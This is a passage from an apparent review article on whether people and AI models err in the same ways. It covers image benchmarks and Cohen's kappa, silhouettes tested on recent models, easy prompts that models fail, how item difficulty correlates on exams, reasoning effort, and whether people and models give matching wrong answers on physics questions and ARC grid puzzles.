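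Preferring shape isn't enough to make a model err as people do, either. Wolff and colleagues list results for two large models on the Model-vs-Human benchmark. ViT-22B chose the shape 87% of the time and OpenCLIP only 60%, but OpenCLIP had a slightly higher κ with people over the whole benchmark (0.28, compared with 0.26).

A related cause is fine detail that people can't make out in a fifth of a second. The optics of the eye blur an image slightly, and the early stages of the visual system pass on coarse patterns better than fine ones, especially when the exposure is short, whereas a network receives every pixel. When Wolff and colleagues blurred the pictures given to OpenCLIP, without retraining it, its κ reached 0.37 and its share of shape choices rose to 96%.

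The model's drop to human-level accuracy can't explain much of the rise in κ, because the original accuracies, 78% for the model and 72% for people, already allowed a κ as high as about 0.84. Those accuracies are averages over many kinds of picture, though, and the limit on κ will have been lower for some of them. Past a certain amount of blur, κ fell again.

Wolff and colleagues also had a computer search for the filter that would maximize κ. The resulting filter kept mostly coarse patterns and reached a κ of 0.38. A filter based on measurements of human sensitivity to coarse and fine patterns reached 0.365. Most other models they tried also agreed better with people when the pictures were blurred.

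This changes the explanation of an earlier result. Imagen, an image generator, had a κ of 0.31 when researchers used it to classify pictures, and they suspected that learning to generate pictures had made its mistakes more like people's. But Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels. OpenCLIP, which doesn't generate images, reached a κ of 0.35 when the pictures were shrunk in the same way. Some of the difference between people and networks therefore comes from the visual information each receives rather than how they process it.

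### What larger training sets changed

By 2021, the best networks had become as accurate as people on most kinds of altered pictures. The 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which introduced Model-vs-Human, tested 52 models on 17 kinds of alteration. Overall, a clear gap in κ remained, but the results fell into two groups.

People were still more accurate than the models on five kinds of picture: sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred images. On these, a model's accuracy predicted its κ almost perfectly, so the more accurate models made errors more like people's. On the other twelve kinds, including noise, low contrast and rotation, models were more accurate than people, and the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors.

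The limit on κ would account for some of this pattern, since it is highest when the accuracies match. But a higher limit only allows more agreement and doesn't create it. If the models' errors had been unrelated to people's, κ would have stayed near zero on all 17, so the rise on the first five reflects errors that people and models shared.

The size of the training set mattered most. The standard networks were trained on about a million photographs. The models that came closer to people included BiT-M, trained on 14 million images, SWSL, trained on 940 million, and CLIP, trained on 400 million images with captions. On sketches, the errors of some of these models overlapped more with people's errors than with those of standard networks, which was not true of any earlier model.

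More data did not always help. Noisy Student learned from 300 million images and was well above human accuracy overall, but its κ with people was poor. This made CLIP's results harder to explain, so Geirhos and colleagues tested other possible causes. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but saw no clear improvement. A ResNet-50 trained with captions, as CLIP was, did badly on altered pictures. CLIP's advantage seems to have come from combining caption training with a different design, the vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates each patch to the others.

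Training on captions may also give a model knowledge that pictures lack. *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a 2026 commentary on a study by Zhang and colleagues, describes monkeys learning to sort images by many rules. Across all the tasks, the monkeys' behaviour was closest to that of networks trained only on images, while people's was closer to that of networks trained to match images with language. For example, the monkeys could learn to separate indoor scenes from outdoor ones, but the rule they learned for Eastern and Western cultural objects didn't carry over to new pictures, a task people did well. How hard some pictures are to sort may therefore depend on the cultural knowledge of the person or model sorting them.

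The 2021 study also found that networks make similar mistakes mainly because they learn from the same images. Geirhos and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same data, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on stylized photographs.

| Kind of picture | κ with a different design, same data | κ with the same design, different data |
|---|---|---|
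| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Stylized | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Line drawings | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Cue-conflict | 0.59 | 0.27 |

In every row, changing the training data lowered the networks' agreement more than changing their design did, though only slightly for silhouettes. Some of the drop may reflect unequal accuracy, since a network trained on stylized pictures should recognize them better. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, meaning cues that work in those pictures but not in general. Whatever the reason, which pictures a network gets wrong depends heavily on what it was trained on, and people have learned to see from very different material.

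### Harder and stranger pictures

Models trained on images from the web have already been trained on many blurred and noisy pictures, so they may do well on blurred test pictures only because they are familiar with blur. *LAION-C* therefore introduces six distortions that rarely occur online. One, for example, rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small unrelated photographs, and another covers it with scraps of other images. The study tested 19 people, who had two and a half seconds per picture, and 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

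On *LAION-C*, the average person got 47% right and the most accurate model 67.5%. The models' κ with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, but *LAION-C* reports no κ between people to serve as a ceiling. The values also aren't directly comparable with those from Model-vs-Human, which averages over separate levels of distortion, because *LAION-C* pools pictures that range from nearly clear to unrecognizable. Two solvers with little in common would still agree to some extent on such a mixture, because both would succeed on the mild distortions and fail on the severe ones.

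GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 54% accuracy, and the best human scores on the six distortions averaged 55%.

| Distortion | Best person | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58% | 43% |
| Vertical lines | 55% | 45% |
| Digital glitches | 79% | 65% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 63% | 80% |
| Covered by geometric shapes | 40% | 54% |
| Covered by scraps of images | 36% | 37% |

The human column combines different people, because nobody saw all six distortions. Even so, the table shows how equal averages can hide different weaknesses. People did better when the picture was broken up, and GPT-4o did better when the lighting changed or shapes covered the object. Some specialized vision models beat people by more when scraps of images covered up to 92% of the object. *LAION-C* suggests that these models used the remaining background, which is plausible, but the study didn't isolate that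 cue.

Xu and colleagues dealt with another difficulty in these comparisons. A strong blur and a strong reduction in contrast may have the same setting on paper and very different effects on people. So they graded the altered pictures in Model-vs-Human by how much each alteration lowered human accuracy. They first converted each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. The score for a condition was then

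Δ = (mean logit on altered pictures − mean logit on clear pictures) / standard deviation on clear pictures.

The more negative Δ is, the harder the condition. A statistical clustering method divided the conditions into four groups: about as easy as clear pictures, moderately hard, very hard, and so hard that people did no better than chance. Xu and colleagues ranked the models separately on the two middle groups, using the average of κ and misclassification agreement relative to the agreement between people.

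Which family of models was most human-like depended on how hard the pictures were. On moderately hard pictures, vision-language models and convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across the whole image) were both more human-like than vision transformers. On very hard pictures, vision transformers were as human-like as vision-language models, and convolutional networks were less human-like than both.

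Convolutional networks' κ came close to zero on heavily blurred or noisy pictures. The pictures were graded by how hard people find them, which doesn't make them equally hard for models, so the networks' accuracy probably fell too far below people's for κ to be much higher. The model families also differ in their training data, and Xu and colleagues leave open how much of the change comes from design. A ranking of models on moderately hard pictures is therefore a poor guide to which ones will make the same mistakes as people on harder pictures.

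No model in the study came near the level of agreement between people. On moderately hard pictures, people missed many of the same ones, to about the same extent for every kind of alteration. On very hard pictures, they agreed less, and how much less depended on the alteration. So even among people, the assumption that a picture is equally hard for everyone becomes less accurate as the pictures get harder.

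### Silhouettes and more recent models

Xu and colleagues' study included CLIP and other fairly old models. Athreya and Malladi (August 2026) tested newer ones, including 23 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They reused 80 of the silhouettes from the 2020 comparison, along with the same ten people's answers.

People got 72% of these silhouettes right, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Only four of those 34 also reached the human-human ceiling of κ = 0.489: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-Pro. The other 30 had a median κ of about 0.38, or 78% of the ceiling.

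The models' higher accuracy could account for some of that shortfall. Their median accuracy was 80% across the 30 models, and a solver at 80% can reach a κ of at most 0.78 with a person at 72%. People also differ from each other in accuracy, by an average of 7 points on the full set of 160 silhouettes, which limits κ between two people to about 0.82. If κ shrinks in proportion to the limit, a typical model's extra accuracy would lower it from 0.49 to about 0.47. The actual median was 0.38, so the extra accuracy would explain roughly a fifth of the shortfall.

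Accuracy matters more for the most accurate models. SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got 84% right. The same rough calculation gives an expected κ of about 0.40 for both, and their actual values were 0.365 and 0.372. Accuracy may therefore explain most of their shortfall.

These estimates depend on the assumption of proportional shrinking, but models with nearly the same accuracy can be compared without it.

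| Model | Accuracy | Highest possible κ with a person at 72% | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 76% | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76% | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 77% | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85% | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The first three models each got 76.2% right, but their κ ranged from 0.22 to 0.51, so knowing that a model is about as accurate as people isn't enough to predict its κ. The limits in the table apply to a comparison with one person. The models were compared with ten people who disagreed among themselves, so the real limits are lower and the best models are closer to them than they appear in the table.

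Athreya and Malladi answer the objection about accuracy in an appendix. They argue that accuracy determines only how often a model succeeds, not whether it succeeds on the pictures that more people get right. Their example is the correlation between a model's result on each picture and the share of people who got it right, which was 0.53 for SigLIP and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. The table largely supports their argument for models with accuracy between 72% and 85%, but the argument is too strong as a general claim because the limit on κ is so low for near-perfect models.

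The four models at the ceiling are the best evidence for step 2 in this line of research. On these silhouettes, each model's errors predict which pictures a person will miss about as well as another person's errors do. GPT-5.4-Pro was the most accurate of all 45 models, so a model can be better than people at a task and still fail on the cases people tend to get wrong, which would have been hard to guess from the networks of 2020.

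The exact number of models at the ceiling is less certain. The test used only 80 pictures, and Klein and colleagues found intervals about 0.2 wide even with 400. GPT-5.4-Pro passed the ceiling by only 0.004 and gave no usable answer for six of the pictures, which Athreya and Malladi left out of its score. The top few of 45 uncertain scores will also tend to include some that were lucky. But seven of the 30 models below the ceiling had a κ of at least 0.45, and a different set of silhouettes could easily put some of them above the ceiling.

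Some newer models were less similar to people than an older one. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored 0.33 and 0.39, compared with 0.59 for Opus 4.6, although they were only slightly more accurate.

Silhouettes may also be an unusually favourable test. They have no texture or fine detail inside the outline, which removes two of the known reasons why networks and people disagree, and they were one of the five kinds of picture on which κ had already risen with accuracy in 2021. The models that did best on silhouettes did not consistently do well elsewhere. In another of Athreya and Malladi's tasks, a model saw three objects and had to pick the one that people most often chose as the odd one out. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 56%. Claude Opus 4.6, whose mistakes on silhouettes were the most like people's, scored 40%, while always choosing the same position would have scored 39%.

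## What people and language models find hard

A model can miss different items from any one person and still have difficulty with the same kinds of item. Step 2 of the argument requires at least that items rank similarly in difficulty for people and models, which is a weaker condition than missing the same items. If the items that are hard for people aren't hard for models, equal accuracy gives no reason to expect the same mistakes.

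To test whether people and a model find the same items hard, researchers correlate the share of people who got each item right with the share of the model's attempts at it that were right. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the order is reversed. Spearman's ρ compares only the rankings, while Pearson's r also uses the sizes of the differences. Unlike κ, both measures work when people and the model differ in accuracy, but if the model makes hardly any mistakes, its results vary too little between items to rank them.

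### Failures on easy items

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling words, naming the largest city within some distance of another, answering science questions and reformatting text. For most tasks, Zhou and colleagues scored difficulty by a feature that makes an item harder for people, such as the number of digits to carry or letters to unscramble. They converted these scores to a common scale using human estimates of how often people would fail.

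Models were right less often on items that people expected to be harder, except for BLOOM on addition. But they also made mistakes on the easiest items. No LLaMA model got 60% right at the lowest level of difficulty, and a model that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail to add 3913 and 92. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium or high difficulty.

The items in this study ranged from trivial to nearly impossible. Almost any solver will do worse on 100-digit additions than on single-digit ones, so a strong correlation over such a range doesn't mean people and models would rank two ordinary exam questions the same way. The scale also records what people expected to be hard, which may differ from what they got wrong.

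### Humanity's First Exam

By late 2026 the best models got nearly all such easy items right, and Kelly and colleagues looked for exceptions. They started with elementary failures that people had posted on social media, sorted them into 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects or reversing a string of letters, and wrote new prompts for each skill. Each prompt had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a model to fail. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four attempts.

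The team then wrote variants that changed the names, the order of the clauses or the layout, but not the task. They again kept only variants that at least one model had failed. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original "seed" prompt and three variants. Kelly and colleagues ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt.

On the full set, several models came close to people's 90.8% on the seeds:

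| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right on 16 attempts, four at each prompt in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% |

The right-hand column is much lower because a model fails a family if it fails even one of 16 attempts. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts. The other half came from prompts that it sometimes got right, so a model doesn't always make the same mistake on the same prompt. People answered only the seeds, so this column has no human figure, though people who got 9% of seeds wrong would presumably get some of the variants wrong too.

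When one of the top 12 models failed any attempt in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four prompts and solved the other three every time. This was true of between 61% and 85% of such families, depending on the model. Different models often failed the same prompt. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed a particular variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 on the other three prompts combined. So the models share an ordering of difficulty with each other, even among prompts that look nearly identical.

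Most of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The largest groups of these were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounts (23%). Many were near misses, and more than half of the miscounts were off by one or wrong in a single element. In another 8% of cases, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for example when a key detail of a well-known riddle had been changed. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under test, assigned these labels, but a second model chose the same cause 84% of the time.

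Letting the models reason for longer helped with text far more than with images. Gemini 4 Carbon was fully consistent on 55% of the mathematical and algorithmic families at low effort and on 97.5% at high effort. On the vision families, its score rose only from 67% to 70%. Zhou and colleagues had left out models with elaborate reasoning, so their finding about easy items is now less true of text, but it still holds for images.

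The order of difficulty for people was close to the reverse of the models' order. People were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic seeds (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%), while the models scored 98% on mathematical and algorithmic seeds and 83% on vision. Across the 19 skills with at least five candidate seeds, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (ρ = −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest skills for people and the hardest for models.

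Nearly all the human errors were slips rather than the result of faulty prompts. For instance, three of four people left out or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence, and three of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

### How selection could produce a reversal

The correlation of −0.64 would be striking in a random sample of simple tasks, but Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that some model had failed. Such a filter can create a reversal where none existed. Imagine a pool with equal numbers of four kinds of prompt:

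| Kind of prompt | People right | Models right | Does any model fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text | 95% | 100% | No |
| Tedious text | 65% | 95% | Yes |
| Clear pictures | 95% | 85% | Yes |
| Crowded pictures | 65% | 75% | Yes |

In the full pool, people get 80% right on both text and pictures. People and models also agree that tedious text is harder than simple text and that crowded pictures are harder than clear ones. But the filter discards the simple text. After filtering, people get 65% right on text and 80% on pictures, while models get 95% and 80%. As a result, people now seem to find text harder than pictures, and models seem to find pictures harder than text.

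Filtering for prompts that models fail could well have selected text tasks that people also find hard. Models are so good at simple text tasks that a prompt had to be unusual to make one fail, and what makes it unusual, such as a long list of letters to track without a computer, also causes people to make mistakes. An ordinary picture of overlapping keys could pass the filter without being hard for people to see.

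The human and model figures also come from different sets of prompts. Human accuracy by skill is based on all 315 candidate seeds, but model accuracy is based only on the 136 that were kept, each of which at least three of the four people had answered correctly. If models also tended to fail the seeds that people found hardest, removing those seeds would raise the models' scores most in the skills where people did worst, which would again push the correlation towards a reversal.

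Kelly and colleagues answer part of this. The five models they used while writing the prompts show the same order of categories on all 315 seeds, so the change of prompts doesn't explain the reversal for those models. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the collection ended, which makes it less likely that the prompts just reflect the quirks of particular models. But all 315 seeds had passed the filter for model failure, so neither check removes the filter's effect.

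Their other comparison covers only the final seeds. Models did slightly worse on prompts that all four people had solved than on those that three had. This held for vision, spatial and reasoning prompts taken separately, so the mix of categories doesn't explain it. But if every prompt had been equally hard, with each person 87.5% likely to solve it, chance alone would have split the 136 final seeds into about 87 with four right answers and 49 with three. The actual split was 86 and 50. It may therefore contain almost no information about which prompts people find harder, and we shouldn't expect it to predict anything about models.

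A study with an unselected sample would have to choose prompts without regard to who fails them, for example from the questions people ask assistants every day, and give the same prompts to people and models. If people's and models' accuracy across skills were still clearly negatively correlated, the reversal would be real. The study would need far more than four people per prompt. It would also need thousands of prompts, because the best model fails only about 2% of attempts even on a set chosen to be hard for models.

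### Exams and charts made for people

Exams written for people are closer to an unselected sample, because nobody picked the questions for having stumped a model. On these exams, difficulty for people and difficulty for models mostly show a weak positive correlation or none, rather than a negative one.

*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked 18 Vietnamese school exams by candidates' average marks and by the marks of several models. The correlation between the candidates' ranking and the model's was 0.04 for the open model Qwen3.5-27B and between −0.14 and 0.22 for five closed models. Mathematics 2025 was the hardest exam for the candidates, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it. The rankings for Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5, which were made by different companies, were similar (ρ = 0.86).

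Eighteen exams are enough to detect a correlation as strong as 0.86, which the study presents as proof that its sample is large enough. But an estimate of 0.04 from 18 exams is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. An exam's average mark also depends on who sat it.

More data is available for comparisons of individual questions. On licensing exams for American doctors and physician assistants, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) compared how hard each question was for candidates with the probability a model assigned to the correct option. Even with the best-matching model for each exam, the correlations were only about 0.33 and 0.39. They were weaker when the comparison used only whether the model answered correctly, probably because that doesn't distinguish a confident answer from a near guess.

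*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found correlations between models and people of 0.32 to 0.56 on one set of reading questions for language learners. The correlations were negative on some history questions for American fourth-graders. Larger models did not match people better in that study, and the largest models were not always the closest to people on the licensing exams.

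*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions from models' results alone and compared it with several measures of what people consider hard. Agreement was weak on ARC, a set of school science questions, and absent or negative for most measures on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge.

These weak correlations are compatible with the strong ones that Zhou and colleagues found. Examiners tend to avoid questions that nearly everyone gets right or wrong, so exam questions span a much narrower range of difficulty than sums that go from single-digit to 100-digit numbers. People and models can agree about which questions are very easy or very hard and still disagree about most of the ones in between.

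A weak correlation could also mean that the human data are noisy. Researchers check for this with a *split-half ceiling*. They divide the people into two random halves, correlate the halves' results across items and adjust for the smaller groups with the formula 2r / (1 + r). A correlation of r = 0.80 between the halves gives a ceiling of 0.89, the correlation expected between two separate groups of the full size. Split-half ceilings are usually far higher than the κ between two individuals because they compare averages over many people.

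Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, calculated such ceilings for CHART-6, a collection of six chart-reading tests. They gave all 851 items to each of eight models ten times. The table shows the model closest to people on each test, counting only the items it answered in a usable format.

| Test | Items | Closest model | Correlation with people | Split-half ceiling |
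|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGR (basic graph reading) | 13 | GPT-4V | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| VLAT (12 common chart types) | 53 | LLaVA1.5-Vicuna-13B | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| CALVI (mostly misleading charts) | 60 | Pix2Struct-0.3B | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| HOLF (bar charts) | 384 | LLaVA1.6-Yi-34B | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| HOLF-Multi (bar, line and scatter charts) | 216 | GPT-4V | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| ChartQA-Human (charts from the web) | 125 | GPT-4V | 0.43 | 0.89 |

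Noise in the human data can't explain gaps this large. Agreement was much closer for broad types of chart question than for individual questions. GPT-4V did well on the types that people did well on, with a correlation of 0.94, though over only six data points.

All eight models are old and were generally less accurate than people. Verma and colleagues note that newer models, such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, solve many complex chart problems, but that nobody has compared them with people as carefully. Their errors might be more like people's, since the errors of four newer models on the silhouettes matched people's about as closely as people's match each other's.

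### Time taken instead of errors made

Some of the closest agreement between people and models in reasoning comes from studies of effort. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the length of this text is roughly comparable to the time a person takes. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues found that models tended to write longer reasoning for problems that people took longer to answer. MIT News summarized this as the same kinds of problems being demanding for both.

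Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that study's correlations as 0.57 on average within a task and 0.97 across its seven tasks. They tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on six of the tasks, leaving out a set of visual grid puzzles. Correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 within tasks and were about 0.89 across tasks.

The match extended to fine details of arithmetic. Carrying a digit slowed people down reliably when a sum was written in numerals but not when it was written in words, and the larger model's reasoning grew longer in the same pattern. This is hard to explain by wordiness alone, although critics have pointed out that such models also write at length about 2 + 2.

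Question length may explain part of the agreement more simply, since longer questions take people longer to read and may give a model more to write about. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for length and still found a clear correlation for GPT-OSS-120B on problems that call for the most plausible explanation. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general relationship on 50 invented words. Only o4-mini's reasoning was longer on items that took people more time.

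Effort is also only indirect evidence about mistakes, because a person and a model may both work longest on the same problem and solve it, then make mistakes on different easy ones. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* provides some evidence that is more direct. The models it tested, like people, failed logic problems more often when the problems were abstract or conflicted with prior expectations, and the models' confidence was related to human response times.

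### Predicting where a model will fail

If people and models rank questions differently by difficulty, people who rely on their own sense of difficulty will misjudge models. To study how people form these judgements, Vafa and colleagues asked participants to estimate how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, from law to arithmetic. For most random pairs, seeing the answer to one question didn't change anyone's estimate for the other, so the team used a small language model to find pairs that would. According to the small model, people were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

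Vafa and colleagues give an example of how this can make a stronger model worse in practice. One model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else. A stronger one can also answer every question on multivariable calculus, but none on single-variable calculus. Users may give the weaker model only arithmetic but trust the stronger one with all of mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it can't do.

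They then scored eight real models, giving credit for people's confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. When both counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For a user who would rely on a model only when at least 99% sure, GPT-4 had the worst score, but the scores ranged only from its 0.379 to 0.392 for the much smaller Alpaca. At that setting almost all the credit comes from doubt about wrong answers, so the scores imply that people would have given either model's wrong answers a roughly 60% chance of being right. People placed too much trust in wrong answers from all eight models, and model size made little difference.

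Each judgement in that study was based on only one earlier answer, so longer experience with the same model might help. But *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* found that people still had an incomplete picture of an AI agent's strengths and weaknesses after observing it, and that they overestimated its performance relative to their own.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reviews research suggesting that people judge image-recognition systems by what they can see themselves. When a detector misses something obvious, they lose trust in it and then underestimate its reliability. This habit would have misled them about counting on Humanity's First Exam, where counting was easy for people and hard for models. But it doesn't always affect what people do. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, bidders did not mark a tool down significantly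 more for failing at easy tasks than for failing at hard ones.

Checking a model's answers catches only some of its mistakes. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge models' outputs, participants often accepted wrong answers, even on items they could recognize as difficult. Relying on their checks was reasonably safe only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, because those answers are simple to verify. Newer models also made checking harder by giving plausible wrong answers where older ones had given no usable answer.

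Models are poor at predicting what people find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to estimate how hard students would find medical, mathematical and other questions. Being good at answering the questions often made a model's estimates worse, and telling a model to answer as a weaker student did not reliably help. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* reports that the estimates were usually too low and agreed more with each other than with the human data. The models were little better at predicting their own mistakes, and even GPT-5 could not reliably predict which questions it would get wrong.

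## Whether people and models give the same wrong answers

Two solvers can miss the same question and give different wrong answers, or miss different questions for similar reasons. A wrong answer is often a clue to what went wrong. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), a dataset of school mathematics answers, gives the example of 1/2 + 1/3, which is 5/6. Students who answer 2/5 have probably added the numerators and denominators separately, a common misconception, but it is much less clear how anyone would arrive at 1/5.

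If a model also answers 2/5, a teacher would recognize the mistake. Misclassification agreement counts how often two solvers give matching answers on items they both get wrong, but many studies use simpler counts or sort the errors by type.

### The wrong answers students choose most

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 exam questions with four options each and the share of students who chose each option. They gave the questions to open models from the Llama and Qwen families. When a model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options.

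Liu and colleagues don't report how often students who got a question wrong chose the most common wrong answer, but their results allow a rough estimate. They scored each of a model's wrong answers by dividing the share of students who chose it by the share who chose the most common wrong answer. The average scores imply that about 60% as many students chose the second most common wrong answer as chose the first, and about 25% as many chose the third. A student who got one of these questions wrong would therefore pick the most common wrong answer a little over half the time, about as often as the models did.

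Much of this similarity depended on the models seeing the options together. When Liu and colleagues instead measured how likely a model was to produce the text of each option without seeing the others, the match fell to 39–44%. Model size mattered less. The largest Qwen model made about a quarter as many mistakes as the smallest, but picked the students' most common wrong answer only slightly more often (59% compared with 52%).

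### How models pick up mistakes from human text

One likely reason for the match is that language models learn from text written by people, which includes their mistakes. The first stage of training rewards a model for predicting what comes next in a text, whether or not it is true. Suppose that 70% of the pages that discuss a question repeat a misconception and 30% give the right answer. The model predicts these pages best if it gives the misconception a probability of about 70%. If it always outputs the most likely answer, it will repeat the misconception every time.

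Later training that rewards right answers can correct mistakes a model has copied from its training text, and on many questions most of that text is right. So we should expect copied mistakes mainly where a misconception is common in writing and later training hasn't removed it.

Early chatbots seem to fit this explanation. Wheeler and Scherr observed that a chatbot's wrong answers to physics questions often mirrored students' misconceptions, according to *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026). But the most widely used physics tests have been online for years, so a model may have learned from the questions and from discussions of them.

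Tufino and colleagues avoided this problem by using 21 unpublished multiple-choice questions about relative motion. The 267 physics students who took the test averaged 62%. Over 30 attempts at each question, GPT-5.2 averaged 73%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%.

GPT-5.2 gave at least one wrong answer on 11 of the questions. Its most frequent wrong answer matched the students' on four of them, about as many as chance would produce with three or four wrong options per question. It rarely missed those four questions. On the other seven, which it missed most often, its most frequent wrong answer differed from the students'.

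In one of these questions, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat moves along it. The drone's speed is greater when measured from the boat than from the bank, whatever the two speeds are, and about 85% of students got this right. All 30 times, GPT-5.2 answered that nobody could tell without knowing the speeds. Its written explanations show that it applied the right physics but misread the drawing, as if the drone were flying partly in the boat's direction.

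Tufino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode off. Turning it on raised the model's average to about 85% and fixed most of the mistakes in physics, but accuracy on the drone question stayed near zero. Many of the remaining errors came from misreading images, as in Kelly and colleagues' benchmark of elementary tasks. Copying a misconception from text wouldn't produce those errors.

### Reconstructing wrong rules in grid puzzles

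Solvers can give a wider range of wrong answers on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) than on multiple-choice questions, because they have to draw the answer themselves. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the result cell by cell.

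In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers that more than 1,700 people and two open reasoning models gave to these puzzles. The models were Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the latter run at three levels of reasoning effort. The most capable models now solve nearly all the puzzles in this version of ARC, so they make few errors to study.

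In one puzzle, each grid contains several shapes, and the rule is to colour the odd one out red and the others blue. In the first two examples the odd shape is also the rightmost, but in the third it isn't. The most common wrong answer colours the rightmost shape red.

LeGris and colleagues explain such an answer by looking for a small change to the correct rule that would produce it:

1. They start with a short program that solves the puzzle. Here it separates the shapes, finds the least common one, colours it red and colours the rest blue.
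2. A language model sees this program and the wrong answer, and proposes changes to at most two, four or eight lines. It makes 15 proposals for each wrong answer. One proposal here might replace "find the least common shape" with "find the rightmost shape".
3. A computer runs each changed program on the new grid. The researchers keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer, with up to two cells of leeway in all but the smallest grids.
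4. They run the surviving programs on the example grids to see which examples the wrong rule would have explained. The "rightmost" rule explains the first two but not the third.

The third step rejects any explanation that doesn't lead to the observed answer. It can't show that the person followed the rule, and usually more than one program reproduces the answer. Before the search, the researchers removed blank grids, copies of grids in the puzzle, and answers that were wrong by only one or two cells, because these were more likely to come from slips than from wrong rules.

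The table shows the results for the 400 puzzles that both people and models attempted. A program that fits all the examples but gives a different answer on the new grid is arguably as good a rule as the intended one.

| Solver | Accuracy | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra simplification | Rule fits some examples | Rule fits all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 52% | 14 points | 22% | 2% |
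| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 63% | 25 points | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 21 points | 20% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 54% | 15 points | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51% | 15 points | 34% | 7% |

**Rules that are too simple.** The programs behind people's wrong answers were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones. Part of this gap comes from the method, which can remove lines but not add them. LeGris and colleagues therefore ran the same search on correct answers, where the programs were 5% shorter. The difference, 14 percentage points, is the extra simplification in the table. The two most accurate models were very close to people on this measure, and GPT-OSS-120B simplified more when it reasoned less.

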